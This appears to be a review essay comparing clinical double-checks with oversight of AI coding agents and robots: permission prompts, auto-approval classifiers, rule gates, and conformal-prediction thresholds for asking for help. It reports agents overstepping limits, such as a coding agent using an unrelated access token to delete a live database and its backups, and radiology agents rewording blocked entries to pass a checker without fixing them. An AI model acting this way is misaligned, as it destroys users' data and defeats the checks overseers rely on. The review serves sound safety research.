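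The benefit of double-checking varied with experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, the catch rate rose from 63.2% with a single check to 82.5% with a double-check, close to the 86% expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. Among less experienced nurses, it was 73.0% with a single check and 67.0% with a double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses also did much better when checking alone than as the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relaxed when they knew someone else would look, as in the last row of the table. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs. The researchers planted more than one error for every two doses. Errors are rarer on a ward, so both nurses would probably miss a larger share of them there.

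### What a match doesn't prove

A successful scan proves that two codes belong together in the computer. Suppose the doctor from the previous section orders Mrs. Lind's insulin in Mr. Brandt's record. The order is in his name and the code on his wristband leads to it, so when the nurse scans the insulin at his bedside, the codes match and the computer confirms the mistaken order.

The wristband may be wrong. If a clerk puts Mrs. Lind's band on Mr. Brandt at admission, every later scan will identify him as Mrs. Lind. The Scan4Safety study lists this among the new risks of barcodes, because staff may assume that a wristband is correct. Similarly, the drug's barcode identifies what the label describes, not what is in the syringe. It also may not show how much the patient was given. Koppel and colleagues describe a 10 mg syringe of morphine for a patient who should get 4 mg. When the nurse scans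 the syringe, the computer records 10 mg unless the nurse changes the entry.

A second nurse can notice some of these things. The nurse may know Mr. Brandt by sight, wonder why a man without diabetes needs insulin, or see that the syringe is too full. But a nurse who only compares the wristband with the screen is doing the same check as the scanner, less reliably. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, only 60% of participants noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the record. The median participant performed one of the seven items in the double-check.

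It therefore makes sense to leave the matching to the scanner and ask the second person questions that need different evidence, such as whether the dose is reasonable for this patient's weight and condition. Pharmacists in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* valued scanning because it replaced a colleague's manual check that they had the correct drug. But Koppel and colleagues saw nurses who relied on the scanner's alarms and stopped reading the label or the wristband, which removed the one check that might have caught a mistake shared by both codes. The patient can often supply evidence that is in neither code. A nurse who asks "What is your name?" before scanning may learn that the patient is Mr. Brandt, not Mrs. Lind.

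## Permission prompts and automatic checks on software agents

A programmer using an AI coding agent has much the same job as the second nurse. The agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, and in its cautious settings it stops to ask permission before an action. Some programmers answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, so software agents provide the largest body of experience with people approving an AI system's actions one at a time.

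### How often people say yes

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, so they evidently read some requests, though people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

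Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic sells the automatic check it compared them with. But even if programmers protecting their own work refused three times as often, they would still approve about 59% of such commands.

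Fatigue is one likely reason. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a gate that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. The second gate may flag more of the dangerous actions, but by the three-hundredth request the reviewer is used to pressing "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust in the agent.

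Many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible answer. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on the script's contents, which the prompt doesn't show. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A nurse who sees only "Start infusion for bed 4?" would also lack the information needed to answer.

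*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This way of supervising can work for a long task that is slowly going wrong, but it can't prevent a harmful action that takes a few seconds.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

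According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the system when it found a mismatch in the login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It took an access token from an unrelated file and sent a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

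When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had not checked. A model's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of the cause. But the known facts fit misgrounding, because the command was valid and carried a working token, yet removed the wrong thing.

The agent already had written instructions against destructive commands that nobody had requested, but written instructions, unlike a confirmation gate, do not block an action. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in healthcare agents. It ran ten models through 1,200 conversations each with simulated patients who wanted appointments, prescriptions and similar help. The agents were instructed to confirm important actions first, yet a common failure was taking irreversible actions without the patient's confirmation. One simulated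 patient responded, "Wait, did you actually send that?" These failures accounted for the largest cluster of low workflow scores among the weaker agents, and stronger agents also skipped confirmations.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting company, gives its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older route meant for programs, which deleted the volume immediately with no undo. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every route. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave the agent more access than that task needed. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion without any check.

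Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Typing the name might not help, because the agent had the volume's identifier in its command and could have copied it, like a doctor who copies the patient's initials from the wrong record. A message to a person would be safer if such messages were rare. Railway's 48-hour delay requires nobody's attention at the moment of deletion, because it makes the deletion reversible. Even so, Crane's customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails, and a hospital couldn't impose such a delay on what a pump puts into a patient's blood.

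### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative to permission prompts in March 2026, and the company began making it the default that August. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can review and reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts resume.

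OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. With Auto-review, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewing model approves around 99% of the requests it receives. OpenAI uses a separate agent for the review because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as another obstacle.

Anthropic also tries to keep its classifier from being primed. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases.

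Withholding those results makes it harder for the classifier to catch a wrong target. In one incident, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a list of running jobs, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The classifier can block this because the user never named that job. But without the list it can't check whose job it is, so it can't verify the target the way a wristband scan verifies a patient.

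The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

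The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real oversteps. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4%, but also released some actions that should have been blocked, which raised the miss rate to 17%.

Results from actual use agree with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its experiment suggests that they will review better if they haven't already answered fifty routine prompts.

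### "Line 40" and "bed 4"

Fixed rules take less computation than a second model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested such rules on 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The rules checked whether the command was grammatical, whether the program it called existed, and whether that program accepted the options given. They caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly stopped 10.0% of the valid ones.

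All the false alarms came from the check on options, which relied on each program's help text. If the help text was incomplete or hard to parse, the rules rejected options that worked. The other two checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests that those two should block a command, while a doubtful option should produce only a warning. Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, a far higher share than an agent would normally produce. If 1 command in 100 were invalid, only about 1 in 11 stops would be for an invalid command.

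These rules would have allowed the command that deleted the PocketOS database, because they test whether a command can run, not whether it has the right target. Many invalid commands also produce an error message that the agent can use to correct them. Althoubi is more concerned with silent failure, in which an action affects the wrong target and raises no error.

To study this, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 code files, then changed the files slightly before applying the edits, as someone else working on the same files might. Some edits identified their target by line number and others by quoting the code to be replaced.

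| How the edit identified its target | Applied correctly after the file changed | Applied silently in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The instruction "replace line 40" can fail for the same reason as "treat the patient in bed 4", because both identify the target by its location and assume that what is there hasn't changed. If someone inserts a line near the top of the file, the old line 40 becomes line 41, and the agent overwrites the wrong line. The edit appears to have worked because the file still has a line 40, just as the ward still has a bed 4. Quoting the code to be replaced identifies the target itself, as a patient's wristband does. If the quoted code isn't there, the edit stops, and the agent can read the file again.

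Identifying a target by name is safer than identifying it by location, but names can still be ambiguous. Edits that identified a function (a named block of code) by its name hit a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even when nobody had changed the file. A hospital with two patients called Lind faces the same risk. Edits that identified their target by quoting it could also miss. When the quoted passage appeared more than once and the program took the first match, about 2% of edits went silently wrong. That figure fell to zero only when the program refused ambiguous matches.

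Refusing edits lowers the success rate, as the results for exact quotation show. Approximate matching recovered most of the refused edits, but it failed silently in 39% of edits with several parts, because each part quoted less code. Althoubi's final method, which requires a minimum quotation length and refuses uncertain matches, made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

### A judge with an adjustable threshold

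Some conditions are hard to write as rules, such as whether a computer screen is ready for the next step. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a recurring office task into a reusable script. Before each step that would change something, a model checks the screen and outputs yes or no on whether the step should run now. The program blocks the step if the probability the model assigned to "no" reaches a threshold, rather than simply following the model's answer.

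If the model gives a 60% chance of "no" (the step should not run), a threshold of 0.78 lets the step run and a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. Lowering the threshold blocks more wrong steps but also more right ones. A designer can set a lower threshold for deleting a file than for opening one. These numbers are easiest to interpret if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the steps it gives an 80% chance of "no" should not run.

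Suh and colleagues tested the check by running correct scripts from unexpected starting states, such as a closed document or a dialog box covering the window. This produced 24 steps that the model should have blocked. They tried two models, both at a threshold of 0.78.

| Model | Correct runs stopped at least once | Wrong steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 (71%) |
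| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0%, depending on the setting | 6 of 24 (25%) |

The second model missed far fewer wrong steps but interrupted more correct runs. The first model might do just as well with a lower threshold, so a fair comparison would give both models the same false alarm rate and then count their misses. The sample is so small that the second model's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Each check took around a second and a half, which is tolerable in office software but would be slow for a moving robot arm.

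### Rules and a model in radiology

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of check on the same tasks. Six AI agents read fictional patient records and wrote entries such as the status of a finding or a summary for a cancer meeting. Of the 48 cases, 43 also had a version in which an outside document contained a misleading statement. In one, a transfer letter gave the wrong side for a patient's collapsed lung.

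Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three levels of protection. The first had only basic controls, such as access permissions. The second added 11 rules that checked, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. The third added a language model that compared each entry with the records.

| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Blocks that stopped a wrong entry |
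|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | 19.4% | none |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| With rules and a checking model | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

Both layers together removed about a third of the serious errors. The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5), but the further drop from adding the model is better supported (a fall of 0.7 to 6.3 points). These figures are averages over six agents from an exploratory analysis. The analyses planned in advance, which examined each agent separately, showed no clear effect.

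Of the 595 blocks, 404 were unnecessary. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a default that rejected any status claim that nobody had written a check for. The agents could revise a blocked entry and try again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. If each block had gone to a radiologist instead, the 404 unnecessary ones would have wasted the radiologist's time.

Blocking an entry didn't always prevent the error either. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one correct block. Sometimes the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. An agent that receives a gate's reasons for blocking an entry can therefore learn how to get the entry through without making it true.

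With both layers active, 17.4% of the misleading versions still ended in a serious error. Agents opened the misleading document equally often whether or not they went on to make a mistake, and 58% of the wrong written statements cited it, so overlooking it was not the main cause. The errors that passed every check resemble a wrong-site operation with a signed consent form. A rule that confirms the transfer letter is genuine, recent and about the right patient can't detect that the referring doctor wrote "left" instead of "right".

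### When models make the same mistakes

Two AI models may miss the same errors, just as two nurses do with look-alike labels. Eminovic and colleagues provide some evidence on how often this happens. With only basic controls, no agent made a serious error in 21 of the 48 cases, while all six did in 3 cases. If the agents' errors had been unrelated, their average error rate implies that at most about 13 cases would have had no serious errors, and most likely no case would have had one from all six agents.

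The agents came from six developers, so using models from different developers evidently doesn't make their errors independent. This is probably because some cases are hard for every model, especially those where a plausible document is wrong. But this was one study of models doing a task, and errors might overlap more or less when models check another model's work.

Using a more capable checker didn't help noticeably. The usual checker was Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model that was also one of the six agents. The researchers replaced it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the two agents that ran on local computers, Gemma and one other. Serious errors were 2.1 percentage points more common with Sonnet as the checker, but the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 8.4, so a real benefit is still possible.

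People and models can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Blocking every command that either a tester or the classifier rejected would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

To catch entries that pass every check but are wrong, Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and asking a person to confirm before the agent closes the task. In the collapsed lung case, the radiologist would see the transfer letter beside the department's own report, which names the other side.

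## Robots that ask for help when they are unsure

Many of the gates described so far stop every action of a certain kind, such as a drug order or a shell command. Robot researchers have instead used the robot's own uncertainty as the trigger. The robot acts if one next step is clearly the most probable and asks a person if several are plausible, so people should get few questions, mostly about hard cases. Much of this work builds on KnowNo, a method introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023).

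### A short list of next steps

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Choosing the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot's planner is a language model that receives the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few examples from other situations. It generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the robot's software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The software then prompts the model for the right letter and records the probability the model gives each one.

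Because the letters are all the same length, using them avoids a bias against steps with long descriptions. A language model builds a sentence piece by piece and multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, so a long description gets a lower probability than a short one even if both steps are equally sensible.

These probabilities are unreliable. A model may assign a probability of 90% to answers that are right only 60% of the time, so a rule such as "ask if the top option is below 80%" has no known error rate. KnowNo instead sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers to decide how many options to keep.

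### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

The researchers first collect a calibration set of situations like those the robot will meet, and a person marks the right option in each. Every case then gets a score:

score = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right option).

A low score means that the model favoured the right option, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled it out. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With N cases and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold q is the score in position

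(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 400 cases and a permitted error rate of 15%, the calculation is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the program takes the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the model gives "plastic bowl" a probability of 0.45 and "metal bowl" 0.40, both are in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl is in the set, so the robot picks it up.

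The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%, and whenever that happens the right option is in the set. In symbols,

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

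This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration cases, which raises q, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

The 85% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of 400 could give a threshold that excludes too much. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure that their set would achieve the promised rate, so they calibrated for a lower error rate than they permitted. By their formula, the robot in the example would use roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st.

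If the prediction set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If the set also contains other options, the robot asks a person, who chooses the right one. As long as the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen option, the task fails only when the right option is missing from the set.

### How much human help it saved

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that treats the model's probabilities as accurate. The simpler rule selects options from the most probable downwards until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. For the tests on real robots, they tuned this rule to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo, then compared how often each asked for help.

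| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's preferences, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Moving objects in an office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

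KnowNo reduced requests for help by 14 percentage points in both tasks, and by up to 24 in a simulation where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls. It still asked at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the robot carries it out successfully.

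The researchers also tested an older model, GPT-3.5, without a physical robot. It was biased towards the letters D and E, regardless of which options they stood for. KnowNo still met its guarantee, choosing the right plan 87% of the time, because it asked people for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

### Long tasks and teams of robots

A guarantee for each step gives little assurance about a long task. If a robot is right 85% of the time at each of ten steps, and the errors are unrelated, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time. The steps are also not independent samples, because what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next.

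KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. Each calibration task gets one score, which is one minus the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If the right options had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.35, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The robot then applies one threshold at every step, and in at least 85% of tasks the right option stays in the set throughout. Longer tasks have more chances of a low probability, so they tend to need a looser threshold and more questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller prediction sets to address this, and reports substantially fewer requests for help.

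A team of five robots with 20 possible actions each has 3.2 million joint actions, which is too many to assign a probability to each. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn, each using its own prediction set and a record of what the others have chosen. This requires only 100 probabilities per round, and the user can see which robot needs help. The method's guarantee covers the whole mission.

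If a robot's set holds several options, the robots first choose again in a different order, and ask a person only after a fixed number of attempts. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order can vary in the calibration missions too. But a new order gives the robots no new information about the world. Stopping at the first order that leaves every robot with one option favours orders in which the model happens to be confident, so the robots may proceed without help while some real doubts remain unresolved.

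Consulting a second model before asking a person has a similar weakness. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into a formal language for planning, keeps only the options that appear in the prediction sets of two models, and asks a person if more than one remains. This reduces the number of questions when the two sets contain different wrong options. But if both sets contain the same wrong option, it can be the only one left, and the system then doesn't ask a person.

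### Robots that generate movements directly

KnowNo chooses among written steps and assumes that the robot can perform them. It doesn't suit a VLA, which produces motor commands directly. Researchers have tried several other methods for VLAs.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot's control model proposes ten movements, a second model predicts what the camera would show after each, and a third describes the results in words, for example "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". A language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above", and conformal prediction sets the threshold for keeping an option. If one movement remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and the recorded correction becomes training data.

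Unlike KnowNo, this method distinguishes unclear instructions from tasks the robot can't do. On ambiguous instructions, its success rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of an earlier method that used a similar judge without calibration. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the gain is three more successes.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, replace the list of options with a small add-on trained to estimate how far the VLA's next movement is from what an expert would do. The robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose it, they run complete calibration tasks with many candidate thresholds and count the failures under each. A candidate passes only if so few failures would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were at the permitted limit. They then use the passing candidate that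 leads to the fewest requests for help.

In simulation, the method reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, although the targets were only 35% to 80%. With one of the three VLAs, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, and the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so the method does find moments when help is useful. But the "expert" was another trained model that answered instantly, and a nurse could hardly guide a robot arm at half of its decision points.

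Liu and colleagues also let the robot store the expert's corrections and use them later. This changes how it behaves, so they recalibrate its threshold with new tasks after every update. A hospital that installs new software on its robots would also have to recalibrate, because the old threshold was set for the robots' earlier behavior.

*CPNav* (2026) also applies conformal prediction, in this case to the moves of a robot searching an unfamiliar building for an object. But *INSIGHT* (2025), which uses changes in a VLA's uncertainty over time to learn when the model needs help, finds conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline and calls for methods designed for extended movements.

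### What an 85% guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over situations like those in the calibration set, so it can hold even if the robot fails often in a less common situation. Suppose 90% of a robot's deliveries are routine and 10% involve a patient who has just moved. If the robot fails in 10% of the routine deliveries and 60% of the others, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%, exactly as promised.

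The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot moves to a different hospital or the same hospital reorganises its wards. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that it assumes the user always gives the right answer. People can answer wrongly or late.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes a very large calibration set. With 400 cases, the lowest error rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is 1 in 401. For anything lower, the threshold would have to be the 401st score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to ask for help every time. To guarantee one error in 100,000, about the estimated rate of wrong-site surgery, the researchers would need 99,999 cases. Ren's team took about an hour and a half to label 400 simple cases, so at that pace the labeling would take around 375 hours. The threshold would then be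 the worst score in the set, so one unusual case could make the robot ask about almost everything.

The guarantee also counts every error once, whether the robot spills a drink or injures a patient. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sets thresholds by the cost of each mistake instead. In the main version, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2 and asking about a clear one costs 1. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, the robot should act only when

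20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), or p > 18/19,

which is about 95%. If the alternative is merely that the instruction is ambiguous, acting on it costs 5 and asking costs nothing, so the robot may act above 5/6, or about 83%. A hospital could raise the cost of a wrong infusion and leave the cost of a misplaced pillow alone, without collecting any new data.

Derner tested this without a physical robot, using small language models that read written scenes and instructions. On household instructions, the average cost per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a rule modelled on KnowNo, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the six model set-ups. In two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, the costs were almost identical (0.052 and 0.053), although the conformal guarantee no longer applied there. Neither method carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions.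 The argument for weighing costs therefore depends more on its reasoning than on these results.

### The wrong patient and no question

The robot with Mrs. Lind's infusion bag would probably not have asked for help. Its instruction and the outdated bed list agree, so its planner might give "hang the bag at bed 4" a probability of 0.97. With a threshold of 0.28, that would be the only option in the set, and the robot would give Mr. Brandt her drug.

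Conformal prediction doesn't correct such confident mistakes if they are rarer than the permitted error rate. Suppose the model almost rules out the right option in 5% of the 400 calibration cases. Those 20 cases have the highest scores, in places 381 to 400. The threshold is the score in place 341, so it would be the same if those 20 scores were only slightly higher than the rest. The guarantee still holds, because it permits some errors, including the one in Mr. Brandt's case.

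The calibration set may not even record the mistake. If the person who labels the cases relies on the same outdated bed list, "bed 4" counts as the right answer and gets an excellent score of 0.03. Ren and colleagues name a related problem as their main limitation. Their guarantee assumes that the text given to the planner describes the objects correctly. If the camera system labels the metal bowl "plastic", the planner can start a fire even when it chooses correctly from the list.

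Misgrounding with high confidence seems to be common. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions named an object that wasn't there, and others were ambiguous, such as "move the wooden block" when there were several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions, and a Google model made for robots held back on 16.5%.

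The models did worst on ambiguous instructions, where KnowNo's method most calls for a question. When an instruction fitted several objects, they held back only 2.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% when the object was missing. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT 5.4's failures and found 964 in which it picked one of several possible targets without asking. In another 702, it treated an uncertain target as confirmed by the picture. More reasoning made the models hold back less often, perhaps because it helped them construct a plausible plan.

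This test measured what the models did by default, without a calibrated threshold. Some of the wrong choices may have had probabilities low enough for KnowNo to ask for help. But other results suggest that a model's uncertainty is often hard to measure. Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so Derner put the same question to each model ten times and counted the answers. All ten agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model, so counting answers does little to distinguish a sound answer from a confident mistake. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), models had to identify the cause of a robot's failed attempt from pictures. Their confidence didn't change with the quality of the evidence.

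Better prompts can reveal some of a model's uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues describe a person who asks a robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten proposed movements go to the right-hand hole, a model that compares them will strongly favour the right. Yuan and colleagues first ask the model what the person might mean, which raises the possibility that the person is left-handed. In Yeke's test, giving Google's robot model instructions and examples that encouraged holding back raised the rate at which it did so from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 cases. But every case called for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The study doesn't show how many sensible instructions the new prompt would also have made the model hold back on.

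Prompts also help only when the available information gives the model a reason for doubt. A careful model may notice that there are two bowls, or that some people are left-handed. But the instruction and the bed list give it no reason to suspect that Mrs. Lind moved at noon, so the robot has to read the wristband even when it is sure who the patient is.

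## Checking a robot's movement against its instruction

A robot can identify the right object and still reach for the wrong one. KnowNo can't catch this error because it checks only which step the planner chooses, and a VLA has no such step to check. Researchers have only recently measured how closely a VLA's movements follow the instruction.

### Plans for objects that aren't there

Some mistakes are visible in the plan before the robot moves. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models a household task and a list of the objects in a simulated home, then made the two inconsistent. In the hardest version, the list contained none of the objects that the task needed, so the right response was to make no plan. In the more demanding of two simulators, the models' plans mentioned between 20% and 71% of the missing objects. For GPT-4o, invented objects rose from 1.0%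 to 36.8% of all objects mentioned. Reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mentioned 62% of the missing objects with reasoning switched on and 47% with it off.

A simple program that compares the plan with the list could catch an invented object but not a substitution. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and there wasn't one, one plan was to turn on the shower instead. When the task was to pick up and stroke a cat, a model's output noted that there was no cat and gave a plan to pick up a pair of trousers. Both plans would pass because the shower and the trousers were on the list.

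Short instructions also make agents more likely to fail. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions by removing details that a person wouldn't need, for example changing "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". They kept a shortened version only if three annotators agreed that it had the same meaning and was unambiguous. Across six agents in simulation, average success fell from 39.7% to 31.8%, and the share of empty plans, which are harmless, rose from 12.4% to 17.9%.

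The same problem appeared on a real robot arm that had to put two earphones on a table. When the instruction no longer mentioned the coloured cubes the earphones lay on, success fell from 50% to 10%, because the robot often chose the wrong objects. With only ten trials, the drop could be due to chance. The simulated results are more reliable, but they count wrong targets together with every other kind of failure, so they don't show how often a robot acts on the wrong object.

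### The same picture with a different instruction

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, isolated the effect of the instruction. They gave a VLA a picture of a simulated table, the robot arm's position and an instruction such as "pick up the black bowl", and recorded the next movement. They then changed only the instruction, to "pick up the ramekin". If the VLA follows instructions, its movement should change.

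Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. To compare two movements a and a′, Jin and colleagues divide the difference in each number by σ, the standard deviation of that number, and calculate the length of the result:

D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also alters the movement slightly. The researchers therefore measured the effects of such rewordings and set a threshold so that 95% of these effects fell below it. A new target counts as changing the movement only if D exceeds this threshold.

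The threshold is set so that about 5% of harmless rewordings exceed it. OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024, exceeded it in 6.8% of 600 cases where the instruction named a different object (95% confidence interval 4.8% to 8.8%). Naming a different object therefore had barely more effect than rewording the request, and the difference could be due to chance.

The instructions were easy to understand. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads pictures and text, identified the new target in all 600 cases, although this only required reading the object's name. In a harder test, the instruction described the target as "the object to the right of the black bowl", so the model had to use the picture. It identified the correct object in 95.8% of cases, while OpenVLA's movement changed in only 7.7%. In another 1,000 cases, where the instructions had several conditions at once or a different order of steps, OpenVLA's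 movement changed in 6.1%.

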